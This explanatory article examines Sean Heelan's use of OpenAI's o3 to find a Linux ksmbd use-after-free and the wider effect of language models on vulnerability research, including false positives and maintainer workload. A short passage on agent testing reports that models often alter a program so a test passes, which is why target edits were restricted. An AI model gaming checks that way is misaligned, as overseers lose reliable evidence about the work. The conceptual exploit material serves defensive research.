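# Sean Heelan on the usefulness of large language models for vulnerability research

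## Sean Heelan and the work of finding software vulnerabilities

Sean Heelan is a security researcher who has spent much of his career trying to automate vulnerability research, which means finding security flaws in software and showing what an attacker could do with them. He has worked independently since 2023 and now focuses on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. He has set out his view of their usefulness mainly in two long blog posts, published eight months apart. The field was changing fast at the time. Josh Aas of the Internet Security Research Group, the nonprofit behind the web-certificate service Let's Encrypt, writes in *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026) that LLMs produced far too many false reports until early 2026, when they became essential to vulnerability research.

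### From reading code to reporting a flaw

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets somebody do what the program's owner never intended, such as read another customer's files or take over the machine. Schneier points out in *The Ethics of Vulnerability Research* that most vulnerabilities appear only when an attacker deliberately exploits them, so people who look for them have to think about how a system could fail.

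Lair (2026), in *From AI Agents to RCE*, describes a working day spent mostly reading code, sometimes thousands of lines, to find the few that matter. The valuable part is noticing something suspicious, such as a program that checks a length in one place but uses it unchecked in another. The researcher then has to work out whether an outsider could make the program reach that spot. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026) divides the work into much the same two parts: matching code against known classes of bug, and working out the conditions under which an attacker can reach and use one.

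If the suspicion proves correct, the researcher writes a report for the software's maintainers, ideally with an input that triggers the fault, and the maintainers write a fix. The flaw is a zero-day until the maintainers know of it and have a fix. Public catalogues list known flaws under a standard identifier, the CVE number. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, has an entry for CVE-2025-37899, the Linux flaw in Heelan's first post. The entry includes a technical description and links to the patches and the post.

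The most important class of flaw for Heelan's 2025 experiment is the use-after-free. In an invented example, a ticket office runs on a server, which keeps a record in memory for each customer who logs in. One field of the record marks whether the customer is a member of staff. Two workers, which are threads of the same program running at the same time, share the record. While worker A is busy with a long request and holds the record's address, the customer logs out through a second connection. Worker B then "frees" the record's memory, which the system may now use for something else. Nothing in the program signals this to worker A, which goes back to the old address and reads whatever is there.

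Often the old data is still there and nobody notices. But an attacker can send the server a message of the right size at the right moment, so that the system stores it where the record used to be. Worker A then reads the attacker's bytes where the staff field was, and opens the staff door. The usual fix is to count how many workers are using the record and free it only when the count reaches zero. Such bugs are hard to see because the mistake is in the order of events, and each worker's code can look sensible by itself. The dangerous interval may also be so short that years of ordinary use never hit it.

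Somebody who spots that worker B fails to wait has found a vulnerability. Writing an exploit, an input or program that uses the flaw, is a separate task and often a bigger one. The attacker has to win the race between the workers and also control what lands in the freed memory. Programs don't give outsiders a command for controlling that memory, so attackers have to make the program create and delete objects until the gaps in memory have the right sizes and neighbours, as Heelan, Melham and Kroening (2018) explain in *Automatic Heap Layout Manipulation for Exploitation*. In 2018 experts still did this mostly by hand. Heelan (2009) wrote in *Finding use-after-free bugs with static analysis* that, for an exploit writer, finding a bug with static analysis "merely puts your shoes on" before a marathon.

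### Automated methods before language models

Fuzzing, one of the older methods, runs a program repeatedly on randomly altered inputs and records the crashes. Better fuzzers also measure which parts of the code each input reaches, then keep the inputs that reach new code and alter them further. Heelan's doctoral thesis, *Greybox automatic exploit generation for heap overflows in language interpreters* (2020), credits this combination with the best record of any approach over the preceding decade for many types of vulnerability. Fuzzing works on large programs, and a crash is strong evidence of a bug. But a fuzzer gives no information about code that its inputs never reach. If a path runs only for one particular eight-byte value, random alteration has about one chance in 2^64 of producing it on each attempt. The ticket-office bug is also hard for a fuzzer to find because the right input triggers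 it only when the timing is right too.

Symbolic execution handles the eight-byte value easily. The tool runs the program with algebraic unknowns in place of real input and records the condition for going each way at every branch. If the program crashes only when 3x + 1 = 22, a solver, which is a program that finds values to satisfy a set of conditions, returns x = 7 at once. Symbolic execution gets harder as the number of branches grows. A loop with one two-way branch that depends on the input has 2^n possible paths after n turns, which is more than a billion at n = 30. Researchers call this path explosion.

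Heelan has helped to measure how much harm this problem does. Galea, Heelan and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Manual Intervention to Address the Challenges of Bug Finding with KLEE*, collected 133 known bugs from eight open-source programs and ran KLEE, a mature symbolic execution tool, on 24 versions of those programs, with each run lasting an hour. KLEE found very few of the known bugs, including only one of the 18 in one version of an image utility. A single branch inside a loop over the input often created most of the paths that KLEE was trying to follow. KLEE also found several bugs in the network tool tcpdump that the researchers hadn't known about. Results improved in many cases, but not all, when an expert added constraints or cut off unpromising paths.

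Static analysis examines a program without running it. Trail of Bits' *The Problem with Dynamic Program Analysis* (2016) argues that a method that executes code can miss any path it does not take, while a static tool can summarise properties of every path, even across millions of lines. Abstract interpretation, the most mathematical form of static analysis, replaces exact values with approximations, such as ranges, that are guaranteed to cover everything the program could do. If a variable is either −1 or 1, an analyser that tracks ranges may record it as "between −1 and 1". That range includes zero, so if the program later divides by the variable, the analyser warns of a division by zero, even though the variable is never zero. The analyser misses no case of the kind it models, but it also produces false positives, which are reports of flaws that do not exist.

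Rule-based analysers such as Coverity and the Clang static analyser are less ambitious. They come with checks for common bad patterns and flag the code that matches. In *Finding 10x+ Performance Improvements in C++ with CodeQL*, Heelan says bug hunters think little of these tools, partly because they are convenient enough that developers already run them, so the easy bugs are gone. He makes an exception for CodeQL, which lets a researcher write a pattern as a database query and look for variations on a known bug. The researcher still has to think of the pattern and spell out the forms it can take in code. Heelan found that his own queries grew long where a sentence of English would have expressed the idea.

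Heelan had also tried static analysis on use-after-frees in 2009. His program, about 850 lines of Python, started from each place where the target freed memory, worked backwards to collect every variable that held the same address, and then searched forwards for a later use of any of them. In what Heelan called "rather brief and unscientific testing", it found a few real bugs each in libxml2, a library for reading XML files, and in the virus scanner Clam AV. Its false positives came from paths whose conditions could never all be true. Because the program followed the order of events along one path at a time, it could not find a bug that needs two workers, like the one in the ticket office.

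### Heelan's research on exploits

The same year, Heelan finished a master's dissertation on the other half of the job, generating exploits automatically. As Heelan (2009) summarises it in *Game Over! Thank you for playing Academia*, the system started from an input that crashed a program and tracked how the input's bytes moved through the program's instructions, which gave a formula for that run. It then added a condition that described success, for instance that the program's next jump should land on the attacker's code, and used a solver to find an input that met both. It handled three kinds of buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory, and it worked on a real server application. *Good News for Script Kiddies?* (Jin, Fu and Li, 2025), in its short history of automatic exploit generation, credits the technique to Heelan and the Oxford computer scientist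 Daniel Kroening and places it just after a 2008 method that used patches as clues. In 2011 Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues followed with *AEG*, the first system to go from program to exploit without help. It produced 16 exploits across 14 open-source projects, two of them for previously unknown flaws.

Heelan later criticized this line of work, including his own. In *PhD Thesis*, a post about the doctorate he began at Oxford in 2016, he argued that all these systems were built on the mistaken idea that a crashing input can become a working exploit in one step. People who write exploits usually throw away most of the original input and treat the bug as one component in a program with several stages.

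So he split the job into stages and tried to automate each. His 2018 paper with Kroening and Tom Melham addressed memory arrangement. Its tool, SHRIKE, took a partial exploit for the PHP interpreter, with markers showing where memory had to be in a certain state. It then tried random combinations of PHP fragments from the interpreter's own test suite until two blocks of memory were the required distance apart. A second system, Gollum, followed in 2019, and Heelan tested it on ten vulnerabilities in the PHP and Python interpreters. Gollum first checked whether an exploit would work if the memory were already arranged, and only then searched for the arrangement. Heelan, whose forecast did not include language models, expected practical systems to grow out of this mix of fuzzing-style search and human help, with symbolic execution in a small supporting role.

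Combining automated tools with human help was an old theme in Heelan's work. Between his two degrees he worked at the security company Immunity. He says in *About Me* that he wrote exploits there and led research on a DARPA-funded tool that let an expert guide an automated search for vulnerabilities. His *Research & Publications* page lists a 2011 magazine article titled "Vulnerability Detection Systems: Think Cyborg, Not Robot".

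### Sysgrok, and how researchers use a language model

In 2019 Heelan co-founded Optimyze, which made a profiler that measures which parts of a company's software use up processor time. Elastic, a search and monitoring company, bought it in 2021. His first published tool built on LLMs came out of this job and was unrelated to hacking. Elastic's *Open-sourcing sysgrok*, from June 2023, introduces the tool, a prototype that passed the output of profilers and other diagnostic tools to one of OpenAI's GPT models and asked for explanations and fixes. One command asked the model for a faster replacement for a given software library. Heelan (2023) reports in *Application optimisation with LLMs* that this usually worked well, but that the model might recommend TurboTiff, which does not exist, when asked to improve on the image library libtiff.

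An LLM reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or pieces of words, and providers charge by the token. In the 2025 experiment, about 3,300 lines of code came to roughly 27,000 tokens, or eight per line. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Ideally a researcher would give the model a whole project, but Heelan wrote in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* that this was impractical in May 2025 because the window was too small and the models performed worse as the amount of text grew. So a person or program had to choose which code to show the model.

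The model can also give different answers to the same question. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software typically picks one at random according to those probabilities. An early difference, such as which function the model examines first, can change the rest of the answer. One run that reports no bug is therefore weak evidence that the code has none, which is why Heelan asked the model each of his questions 100 times in 2025.

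The uses described so far are single queries, in which the model answers a prompt and a person decides what to do with the answer. An agent is a model in a loop with tools. Sysgrok already had an experimental agent that took a complaint, such as a slow web server, and asked the model what to do. It then ran the commands the model chose on the affected machine and fed the results back for the next decision. The loop makes a large difference in security work because the model can test an idea and correct it. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* (2026) says that people mostly used the LLMs of 2025 like a static analyser, asking them to find bugs in a file, and mostly got reports that nobody could reproduce. An agent can keep improving a crash until it becomes a full exploit.

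Expectations of language models' ability to write exploits were low when Heelan first took up the subject. In a paper also from May 2025, Jin and colleagues gave five models standard security exercises with the variable and function names replaced by meaningless ones. None produced a working exploit, although GPT-4o, the strongest of the five, typically made only one or two errors per attempt. The newer "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, came out too late to be included.

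Heelan had an unusual basis for judging those newer models, because he had built or tested several of the older kinds of tool and had published on where they fail, including where his own did. His forecasts could still be wrong, and he now has a professional interest in LLM-based automation. On 22 May 2025 he reported that OpenAI's o3 model had found a zero-day in the Linux kernel, and concluded that LLMs had become worth an expert's time on real problems. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, published on 18 January 2026, he drew on a new experiment with agents to argue that the number of tokens a group can use, rather than the number of hackers it employs, may soon limit what it can attack.

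## Why o3 changed Heelan's view of language models

Heelan (2025) recounts in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* that he began auditing ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network using the SMB protocol, as a break from language models. He was reading the code himself when OpenAI released o3, and he couldn't resist using the bugs he had already found as a quick benchmark. He used no agent and gave the model no tools, and each run was one prompt and one answer.

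### The benchmark

The flaw he chose, CVE-2025-37778, is a use-after-free in the code that logs a user in through Kerberos, a common authentication system. The server's record of each session points to an object that describes the user. If a client with a valid session authenticates again, the server frees the old user object and calls a function that should supply a new one. OSV's *CVE-2025-37778* (2025), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities, explains that this function may return without doing so. The session then still points to the freed memory, which the login code goes on to use.

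Heelan thought the bug's difficulty was about right. An auditor has to work out how a client can create the state in which the server frees the object, see that authentication can fail without leaving a replacement, and find the code that uses the old pointer. But Heelan could have explained all of this to a colleague in ten minutes, and it takes little knowledge of SMB or the rest of the kernel. The ksmbd functions on the path from an incoming packet to the bug total about 3,300 lines.

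He also had to decide which code to show the model. Picking functions by hand would have given away part of the answer, so he wanted a rule that an automatic tool could follow. SMB clients send commands such as "session setup" and "logoff", and ksmbd has a handler for each. Heelan gave o3 the session setup handler and the functions it calls, directly or indirectly, to a depth of three. He added the code that receives requests, selects a handler and closes connections. He chose a depth of three to include everything the flaw involved, so the rule was not entirely neutral.

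In the prompt, Heelan described ksmbd and the attackers it might face, told o3 to look for use-after-frees, and urged it to report nothing rather than risk a false positive. He had not run enough tests to know whether these instructions helped, and he compared writing them to "saying a prayer".

Heelan ran the query 100 times on about 27,000 tokens of code, and o3 found the flaw in 8 runs. He also reports 66 runs that found no bug and 28 false positives, which brings the total to 102, and he does not explain the extra two. If the runs are independent, a researcher with an 8% success rate needs about 36 runs for a 95% chance of finding the flaw at least once. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found it in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 found it in none.

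### The flaw Heelan had missed

Next he gave o3 the handlers for every command, about 12,000 lines or 100,000 tokens. If o3 could work with that much code, a tool could simply give it whole files. It found the Kerberos flaw in one run out of 100. At that rate, it would need about 300 runs for the same 95% chance of finding the flaw. But in the output of the other runs, Heelan found a report of a similar flaw in the logoff handler that he hadn't known about. Willison (2025), the programmer whose command-line tool Heelan used for the queries, takes the post to mean that this flaw also came up in just one run.

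The new flaw, CVE-2025-37899, closely resembles the ticket-office bug. From version 3.0, SMB lets a client attach a second connection to an existing session, so two workers can serve the same session at once. When the client logs off on one connection, the handler waits for that connection's requests to finish and then frees the user object. It does not wait for requests on the other connection, where a worker may be about to read the same object. ksmbd counts the workers using the session but not those using the user object.

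The logoff handler waits, frees the object and clears the pointer, which looks like careful code when read from top to bottom. To see the bug, a reader has to know that a session can have two connections, ask which of them the wait covers, and imagine a second handler running in the meantime. o3's report gave an ordinary write request as an example of what the second handler might be processing. In the maintainers' description, which INCIBE reproduces, the second connection is still joining the session when the first one logs off.

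The report also exposed a mistake by Heelan. His patch for the Kerberos flaw, which the kernel's developers had committed on 15 April 2025, set the pointer to NULL (meaning "points to nothing") straight after the free. The logoff handler already did this and was still vulnerable, because another worker can use the pointer in the short gap after the free and before the pointer is set to NULL. Heelan had exploited the two-connection feature to reach an earlier ksmbd bug, but he hadn't thought of it here. The remaining gap received its own CVE number, and *CVE-2025-37924 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes it in much the same terms. Heelan also wrote the second patch.

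When Heelan went back to o3's reports on the Kerberos flaw, he found his own mistake in some of them and, in others, a warning that clearing the pointer was not enough. He concluded that in theory he would have done a better job with o3 than without it. But there were so many false positives that he doubted he would have read each report carefully enough to notice the warning.

### How much the experiment supports

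Heelan concluded that o3 was a leap forward in language models' ability to reason about code. He wrote that o3 had a reasonable chance of solving, or helping to solve, a problem that fits in fewer than 10,000 lines of code. He thought it could make experts significantly more efficient, but he did not expect it to replace them.

The numerical case for a leap is his comparison with Sonnet 3.7, which he called a two- to threefold improvement. Fisher's exact test shows how easily chance could produce it. Suppose the two models are equally good, so that the 11 successes fall at random among the 200 runs. The probability that exactly k of them fall among o3's 100 runs is

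P(k) = C(100, k) × C(100, 11 − k) / C(200, 11),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For k = 8, 9, 10 and 11 this gives 0.0776, 0.0243, 0.0045 and 0.0004, or about 0.107 in total. Doubling it, to allow for an equally large gap in Sonnet's favour, gives p ≈ 0.21. Two equal models would produce a gap at least this wide in about one experiment in five, which is weak evidence of a difference. The same test gives about 0.007 for o3 against Sonnet 3.5, so luck is a poor explanation there. It gives about 0.03 for o3's drop from eight successes to one on the longer code. On these counts, Heelan had better evidence that more code hurt o3 than that o3 beat Sonnet 3.7.

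More runs would have narrowed the uncertainty about this one flaw but given him no information about others. The prompt named the type of bug, so the models did only part of an auditor's work. Its untested wording may also have suited one model better than another. In *I used o3 to find a remote zeroday*, an online discussion of the post, a reader suspected that Heelan had run Sonnet 3.7 without its optional thinking mode, which would explain why its reports looked like a stream of thought. Heelan does not mention the setting in the post. If the reader was right, part of the gap between the models came from how he ran them.

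The new flaw supports the conclusion much more strongly. Heelan dates his change of mind to reading the report of it, and the report's value doesn't depend on comparing two small counts. The flaw was real, and the maintainers fixed it. o3 can't have remembered it from a published description, since none existed.

Heelan helped o3 by choosing the program and telling it what to look for. A commenter under his post also found it unsurprising that the new flaw resembled the benchmark, which involves the same user object. This objection has some merit, but Heelan knew the object and the code well and had still missed the new flaw. One discovery does not establish a success rate. Heelan's claim that o3 has a "reasonable chance" on code below 10,000 lines rests on a single known flaw, which o3 found 8% of the time at 3,300 lines and 1% of the time at 12,000, with no measurement in between. It found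 the new flaw in the 12,000-line experiment, above his limit.

A language model had already found an unknown flaw in widely used software. Google's Big Sleep system found one in the database SQLite in autumn 2024, according to *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs*, an article by Irregular, a company that tests what AI models can do in security. Heelan claimed only that, as far as he knew, nobody had publicly discussed a model finding a flaw of this kind, caused by several connections sharing an object. Such finds are less unusual now. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) reports about 200 distinct crashes in the Linux kernel from LLM-assisted methods. One came from a timing flaw in the networking code, which a fuzzer hit with a model's help. An agent then worked out the cause from the crash report and wrote a program to confirm it.

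### Human auditor or fuzzer

Heelan's broadest conclusion was that language models are far closer in creativity, flexibility and generality to a human code auditor than to symbolic execution, abstract interpretation or fuzzing. The same commenter objected to the words "reasoning" and "comprehend", arguing that a model only predicts which text comes next. Heelan replied that he didn't mean to imply human qualities and that "solve" would do as well. He found it more useful to think of a model "like fuzzing where you are sampling from a distribution", and said it doesn't matter if 99% of the answers are nonsense if an automatic check can filter them.

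The two comparisons are compatible because they describe different things. A researcher uses o3 much as he uses a fuzzer, running it many times and keeping the findings that pass checking. The bugs o3 can find are closer to those an auditor can find. It worked from a description of the target in English, needed no running copy of the program, and combined a rule of the protocol with the details of one handler. Still, o3 found the bug in only about one of every twelve readings of 3,300 lines, and a human auditor is not usually that inconsistent.

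### More code, newer models

o3 is long out of date, and so is its context window. Its trouble with longer code has lasted better. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested five models in April 2026 on two known flaws, one in each of the operating systems OpenBSD and FreeBSD, that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found. Each model tried each flaw eight times with the whole source file and eight times with only the function that contained the flaw. The table counts the runs in which three of the models put the right function first and also explained most of the OpenBSD flaw, or the key mechanism of the FreeBSD one.

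| Model | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, one function | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, one function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The gap is much wider than o3's, and length is only part of the reason. A person who gives the model the right function has already done the searching, which is most of an auditor's job. Semgrep, which sells code scanners, recommends using a scanner to pick out suspicious places before a model looks at them.

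Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, came closer to testing length alone. They gave four smaller models a function known to be vulnerable, either by itself or with the functions it calls or those that call it. The extra code should have helped, because these flaws depend on how functions interact. But GPT-4.1 Mini's detection rate fell from 74% to 54% with the called functions added, and GPT-5 Mini's fell from 88% to 77% with the callers added. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no statistically significant change. Every function in the test was vulnerable, however, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%.

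Agents can open files as they need them instead of taking in everything at once, but they can also stop looking too soon. *Antaeus* (2026) describes agents that inspected only some of a project's functions, even when the researchers gave them a ranked list. The Antaeus system, which analyses every function under consideration, found 20 of 35 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7 and again with the newer Opus 4.8, while the best rival system tested found 13. *Antares* (2026) tested a small model on naming the files that contain a flaw. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed files and wrong ones, the model scored 0.55 on the simplest quarter of the cases and less than 0.04 on the most complex. Large projects contain many harmless passages that look like the dangerous one. Even GPT-5.5 failed on some cases that other models partly solved.

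In 2025, a developer who writes as noperator returned to Heelan's benchmark and narrowed the search before using GPT-5. As noperator explains in *slice*, a deliberately loose CodeQL query over all 26,400 lines of ksmbd produced 1,722 possible use-after-frees. A limit on call depth cut these to 217, a cheap model cut them to about nine, and GPT-5 analyzed those. This process found the Kerberos flaw in all ten runs, at about $3.35 a run. noperator had written the query with the known flaw in mind, and GPT-5 was newer than o3, so the result does not separate the effect of the filter from that of the model.

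### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest test of automated systems from that period was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs, which seven teams' systems had to find and patch without human help. Together the systems found 54, or 86%, and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA first reported 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number, so some older accounts give 77%. At the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 22 flaws, or 37% of the total, and patched 15 (DARPA, 2024).

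Language models don't deserve the credit for all 54. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same programs, and it triggered 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The contestants together found 22 of the 29 that it missed. Zhang and colleagues attribute this largely to language models, because three of the teams used bug-finding systems that were little more than basic fuzzing and a model, and each still found several flaws that the fuzzer could not. The models wrote valid input in complicated formats such as PDF, and they got past checks involving compression or special encodings, which random changes to the input fail to pass. They failed on inputs that needed several cryptographic steps in a row.

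Code length matters here too. Fifteen of those 22 flaws were in challenges that showed the system which lines had just changed. The changes that contained planted flaws were at most about 1,400 lines long, well within the limit Heelan had suggested for o3.

The final ranking is a poor guide to which system was best at finding bugs. One target, the network tool Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space once built, and Zhang and colleagues think this probably stopped the systems that finished second and third. They estimate that a system using only ordinary fuzzing and a basic patching agent would have finished in the top three if it had kept running.

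## False positives, and why Heelan advises using the models anyway

Heelan put o3's signal-to-noise ratio (correct reports to false ones) at about 1:50 in the 12,000-line experiment. On the 3,300 lines of session setup code, the model had produced 8 correct reports and 28 false ones, a ratio of 1:3.5.

Heelan's 1:50 ratio means he had about 50 false reports to read for each correct one, but he does not explain how he arrived at it. If he counted only the new logoff flaw as correct, o3 made about 50 false reports in its 100 runs. If he also counted the run that found the Kerberos flaw, o3 made about 100.

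### What fifty false reports cost

If each run finds a given flaw with probability p, independently of the other runs, the chance of finding it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

At p = 0.08, the rate for the Kerberos flaw on the shorter code, eight runs give a 48.7% chance of finding it at least once, and nine give 52.8%. At p = 0.01, the rate on the longer code, it takes 69 runs to pass 50%. Independence is a fair assumption because every run starts afresh from the same prompt. The value of p is much less certain. One success in 100 runs is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%, so the number of runs needed to pass 50% could be as low as 13 or as high as 2,700.

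The runs take little of a researcher's time, but triage, which means checking which reported flaws are real, can take a lot. If each false report takes half an hour to dismiss, fifty of them take 25 hours, or about three working days, for one real flaw. At the shorter code's ratio, finding one real flaw takes an hour and three quarters of triage. Half an hour is only an assumption. A report that repeats an earlier mistake might take a minute to dismiss, while one about the timing of two connections could take an afternoon.

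### Heelan's case for adoption

Heelan thought the models were worth using despite the false positives. He wrote that even if models never improved beyond o3, everyone in vulnerability research should work out which parts of their work would benefit from a model and build the tools to connect one, which would include finding ways to deal with the false positives.

This is a strong argument, partly because it doesn't depend on a forecast. Three days is not long to spend finding a flaw in the Linux kernel that an attacker could reach over a network, particularly one that an expert had missed in code he knew well. A false report takes the researcher some time to read but does no other harm, provided that he checks it before sending it to anybody else. Heelan also did not see o3 as a threat to expert researchers, and told them that "the machines aren't about to replace you".

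Heelan admits that the noise might have kept him from reading every report carefully. That would undermine the 25-hour estimate, which assumes that he recognises the correct report when he reaches it. If he overlooks half of the correct reports, he needs two on average to find a flaw, and the expected time doubles to 50 hours.

He could also have spent those hours reading the code. Reading 12,000 lines in 25 hours means reading 480 lines an hour. An auditor who can keep up that pace and would notice the flaw on a single reading does as well without the model, and may also notice other kinds of flaw. But Heelan had been auditing ksmbd by hand and had not noticed this one. He doesn't say how long he spent on the audit or on the reports, so it's unclear which took less time.

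In the online discussion *I used o3 to find a remote zeroday*, one commenter called 1:50 a great ratio for finding a needle in a haystack. Another pointed out that Heelan's familiarity with the code made him unusually well placed to triage the reports. Someone new to ksmbd would probably need more than half an hour per report, and many people who run these models never check the reports.

### The cost to maintainers

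Unchecked reports go to the maintainers. The best-documented case is curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data over the internet. In May 2025, the month of Heelan's post, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced that he would ban anyone who submitted "AI slop". He said the project had not yet seen one valid security report made with AI help. Willison's *50 posts tagged “ai-security-research”* reproduces the statement and several of Stenberg's later ones.

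Two months later, about 5% of the year's reports to curl had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). Three or four people each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report. At that rate, 50 false reports would take the team at least 75 hours, three times as long as they would take a lone researcher spending half an hour on each. Some of the team had only about three hours a week for curl. AI accounted for only part of this work. Stenberg classed about a fifth of the submissions as slop, though he suspected that people had used AI for others too.

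At the FOSDEM conference in early 2026, Stenberg estimated that one report in 20 or 30 was real, down from one in six, according to the Linux news site LWN. The project stopped paying rewards for reports at the end of January.

None of this contradicts Heelan's advice, which he addressed to researchers who would do their own triage. But at his ratio, someone who skips triage can easily produce 50 plausible reports and leave maintainers to check them.

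### Filters and tests

The simplest way to reduce false positives is to give the model fewer candidates to judge. Slice, noperator's tool, cut its 1,722 candidates to about nine before passing them to GPT-5. A cheap model made the last cut by checking only whether the program could reach the later use after the free and whether both involved the same object. GPT-5 usually kept one of the nine. In ten runs, noperator got ten correct reports of the Kerberos flaw and one other report, which he had not yet checked. Even if that one is false, the ratio of correct to false reports is 10:1, against Heelan's 1:3.5.

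The filter can discard real flaws. CodeQL's built-in queries for this type of bug had found nothing, which noperator attributes to their being tuned for few false positives, so he built a looser query around the known flaw. The code he scanned predates both of Heelan's patches, so it still contained the logoff flaw that o3 had found without a filter, but none of the ten runs reported it. The test shows that Slice can cheaply find a flaw whose pattern is already known, but we can infer little from it about how many unknown flaws Slice would find.

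A researcher can also keep the long list and sort it better. Caleb Gross, who goes by noperator, argued in an October 2025 talk that the bottleneck is often deciding what to examine. Scoring each item separately doesn't help much because the scores bunch at the top. More than 200 flaws catalogued that year had the maximum severity of 10. His second tool, Raink, shuffles a list into small groups, asks a model to rank each group, and repeats this with the items that keep coming first. He tried it on a firewall update that changed about 1,500 functions, and it ranked the function containing the security fix near the top.

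Running the program gives much stronger evidence than ranking. In the 2025 discussion, a commenter suggested letting an agent send inputs to ksmbd until the kernel's memory-error detector reported an error. Another objected that models often alter a program to make a test pass, and the proposed fix was to deny the agent permission to change the target.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a system of this kind at full scale. Mozilla had tried code audits with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, but they produced too many false positives to be practical on a larger scale. In early 2026 it built an agent that looks for a bug in a given file, writes a test case to trigger it, and runs the test. The system drops any suspected bug that the agent can't reproduce. The agent may alter Firefox only in a process that Mozilla assumes an attacker already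 controls.

With this system, Claude Mythos Preview found 271 security bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high in severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. It credits both better models and its own improved methods, but does not say how much each contributed. It also does not say how many false leads the agent abandoned, although those used computing time rather than engineers' time.

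### When most reports are accurate

Stenberg writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April 2026 slop was no longer a problem for curl, and 15 to 16% of the reports it received were genuine vulnerabilities, about the same as in 2024. The team now had to deal with five or six other reports for each genuine one, down from 19 in mid-2025.

The end of the rewards may have helped, since it came just before the improvement and removed a reason to send junk. It can't be the main explanation, because people from more than 25 other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend. In a comment that Willison reproduces, Willy Tarreau, who works on the Linux kernel's security list, said that reports there had risen from about ten a week, in a year when the growth was all slop, to between five and ten a day in 2026. Most of the new reports were correct.

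A better ratio has not reduced the work of assessing reports. Stenberg writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), the slides for an October talk, that a report takes hours to days to assess, and that the better ones take longer. Later that month, curl received about ten new reports a day for several days running, according to his weekly letter, *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. In response, the project made all but the most serious reports public, partly so that outsiders could help assess them, as he explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026).

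By then his complaint was about judgement. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg writes that the reports are typically accurate but far too long, and that AI is still bad at telling an ordinary bug from a vulnerability. Human reporters, he adds, are bad at it too. In November, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once, and Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's initial verdicts:

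| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The completely wrong report had the issue backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the weakness it described. Whether these results are good depends on what counts as signal. Correct reports outnumber false ones by 41 to 4 if any real fault counts, but the ratio of signal to noise is 1 to 8 if only vulnerabilities count.

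Mozilla treats a memory error such as a use-after-free as serious as soon as a detector reports one. It assumes that somebody could exploit the error with enough effort, and usually doesn't build an exploit to check. The curl team had recently raised its standard and now rejects more reports as too unlikely to matter. The gap between Mozilla's 271 security bugs and curl's five vulnerabilities is therefore partly due to different definitions.

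AI companies have published less about their models' errors than these maintainers have. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (April 2026), Bruce Schneier and David Lie object that Anthropic did not disclose how often Mythos had wrongly flagged sound code. Anthropic did report that security contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's findings, with 89% agreement on severity. Schneier and Lie call this impressive but incomplete. A high score on 198 findings is much less impressive if the model first produced 25,000 candidates than if it produced 250. They add that, in independent tests of similar models, those that caught nearly every real bug also reported plausible-sounding flaws in code that had already been fixed.

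Outside evidence appeared the next month, after Anthropic had offered open-source projects access to its latest model. In *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Tsai quotes Stenberg's account of five findings in curl. The team confirmed one as a vulnerability, judged one an ordinary bug and rejected three as false positives because they described limits that curl's documentation already mentions. Five findings are too few to estimate a false-positive rate, but they show that some false positives were still reaching maintainers. They also show that testing can confirm how a program behaves without establishing whether that behaviour is a flaw.

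### Whether experts will be replaced

Ten months after Heelan told experts that they were safe, the veteran researcher Thomas Ptacek predicted in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* that AI agents would take over most human vulnerability research. He and Erin Ptacek published the piece on 30 March 2026, according to Jericho's *Vulnerability Research Isn’t Cooked; It’s Burned Beyond Recognition* (2026), a reply that largely agrees with it.

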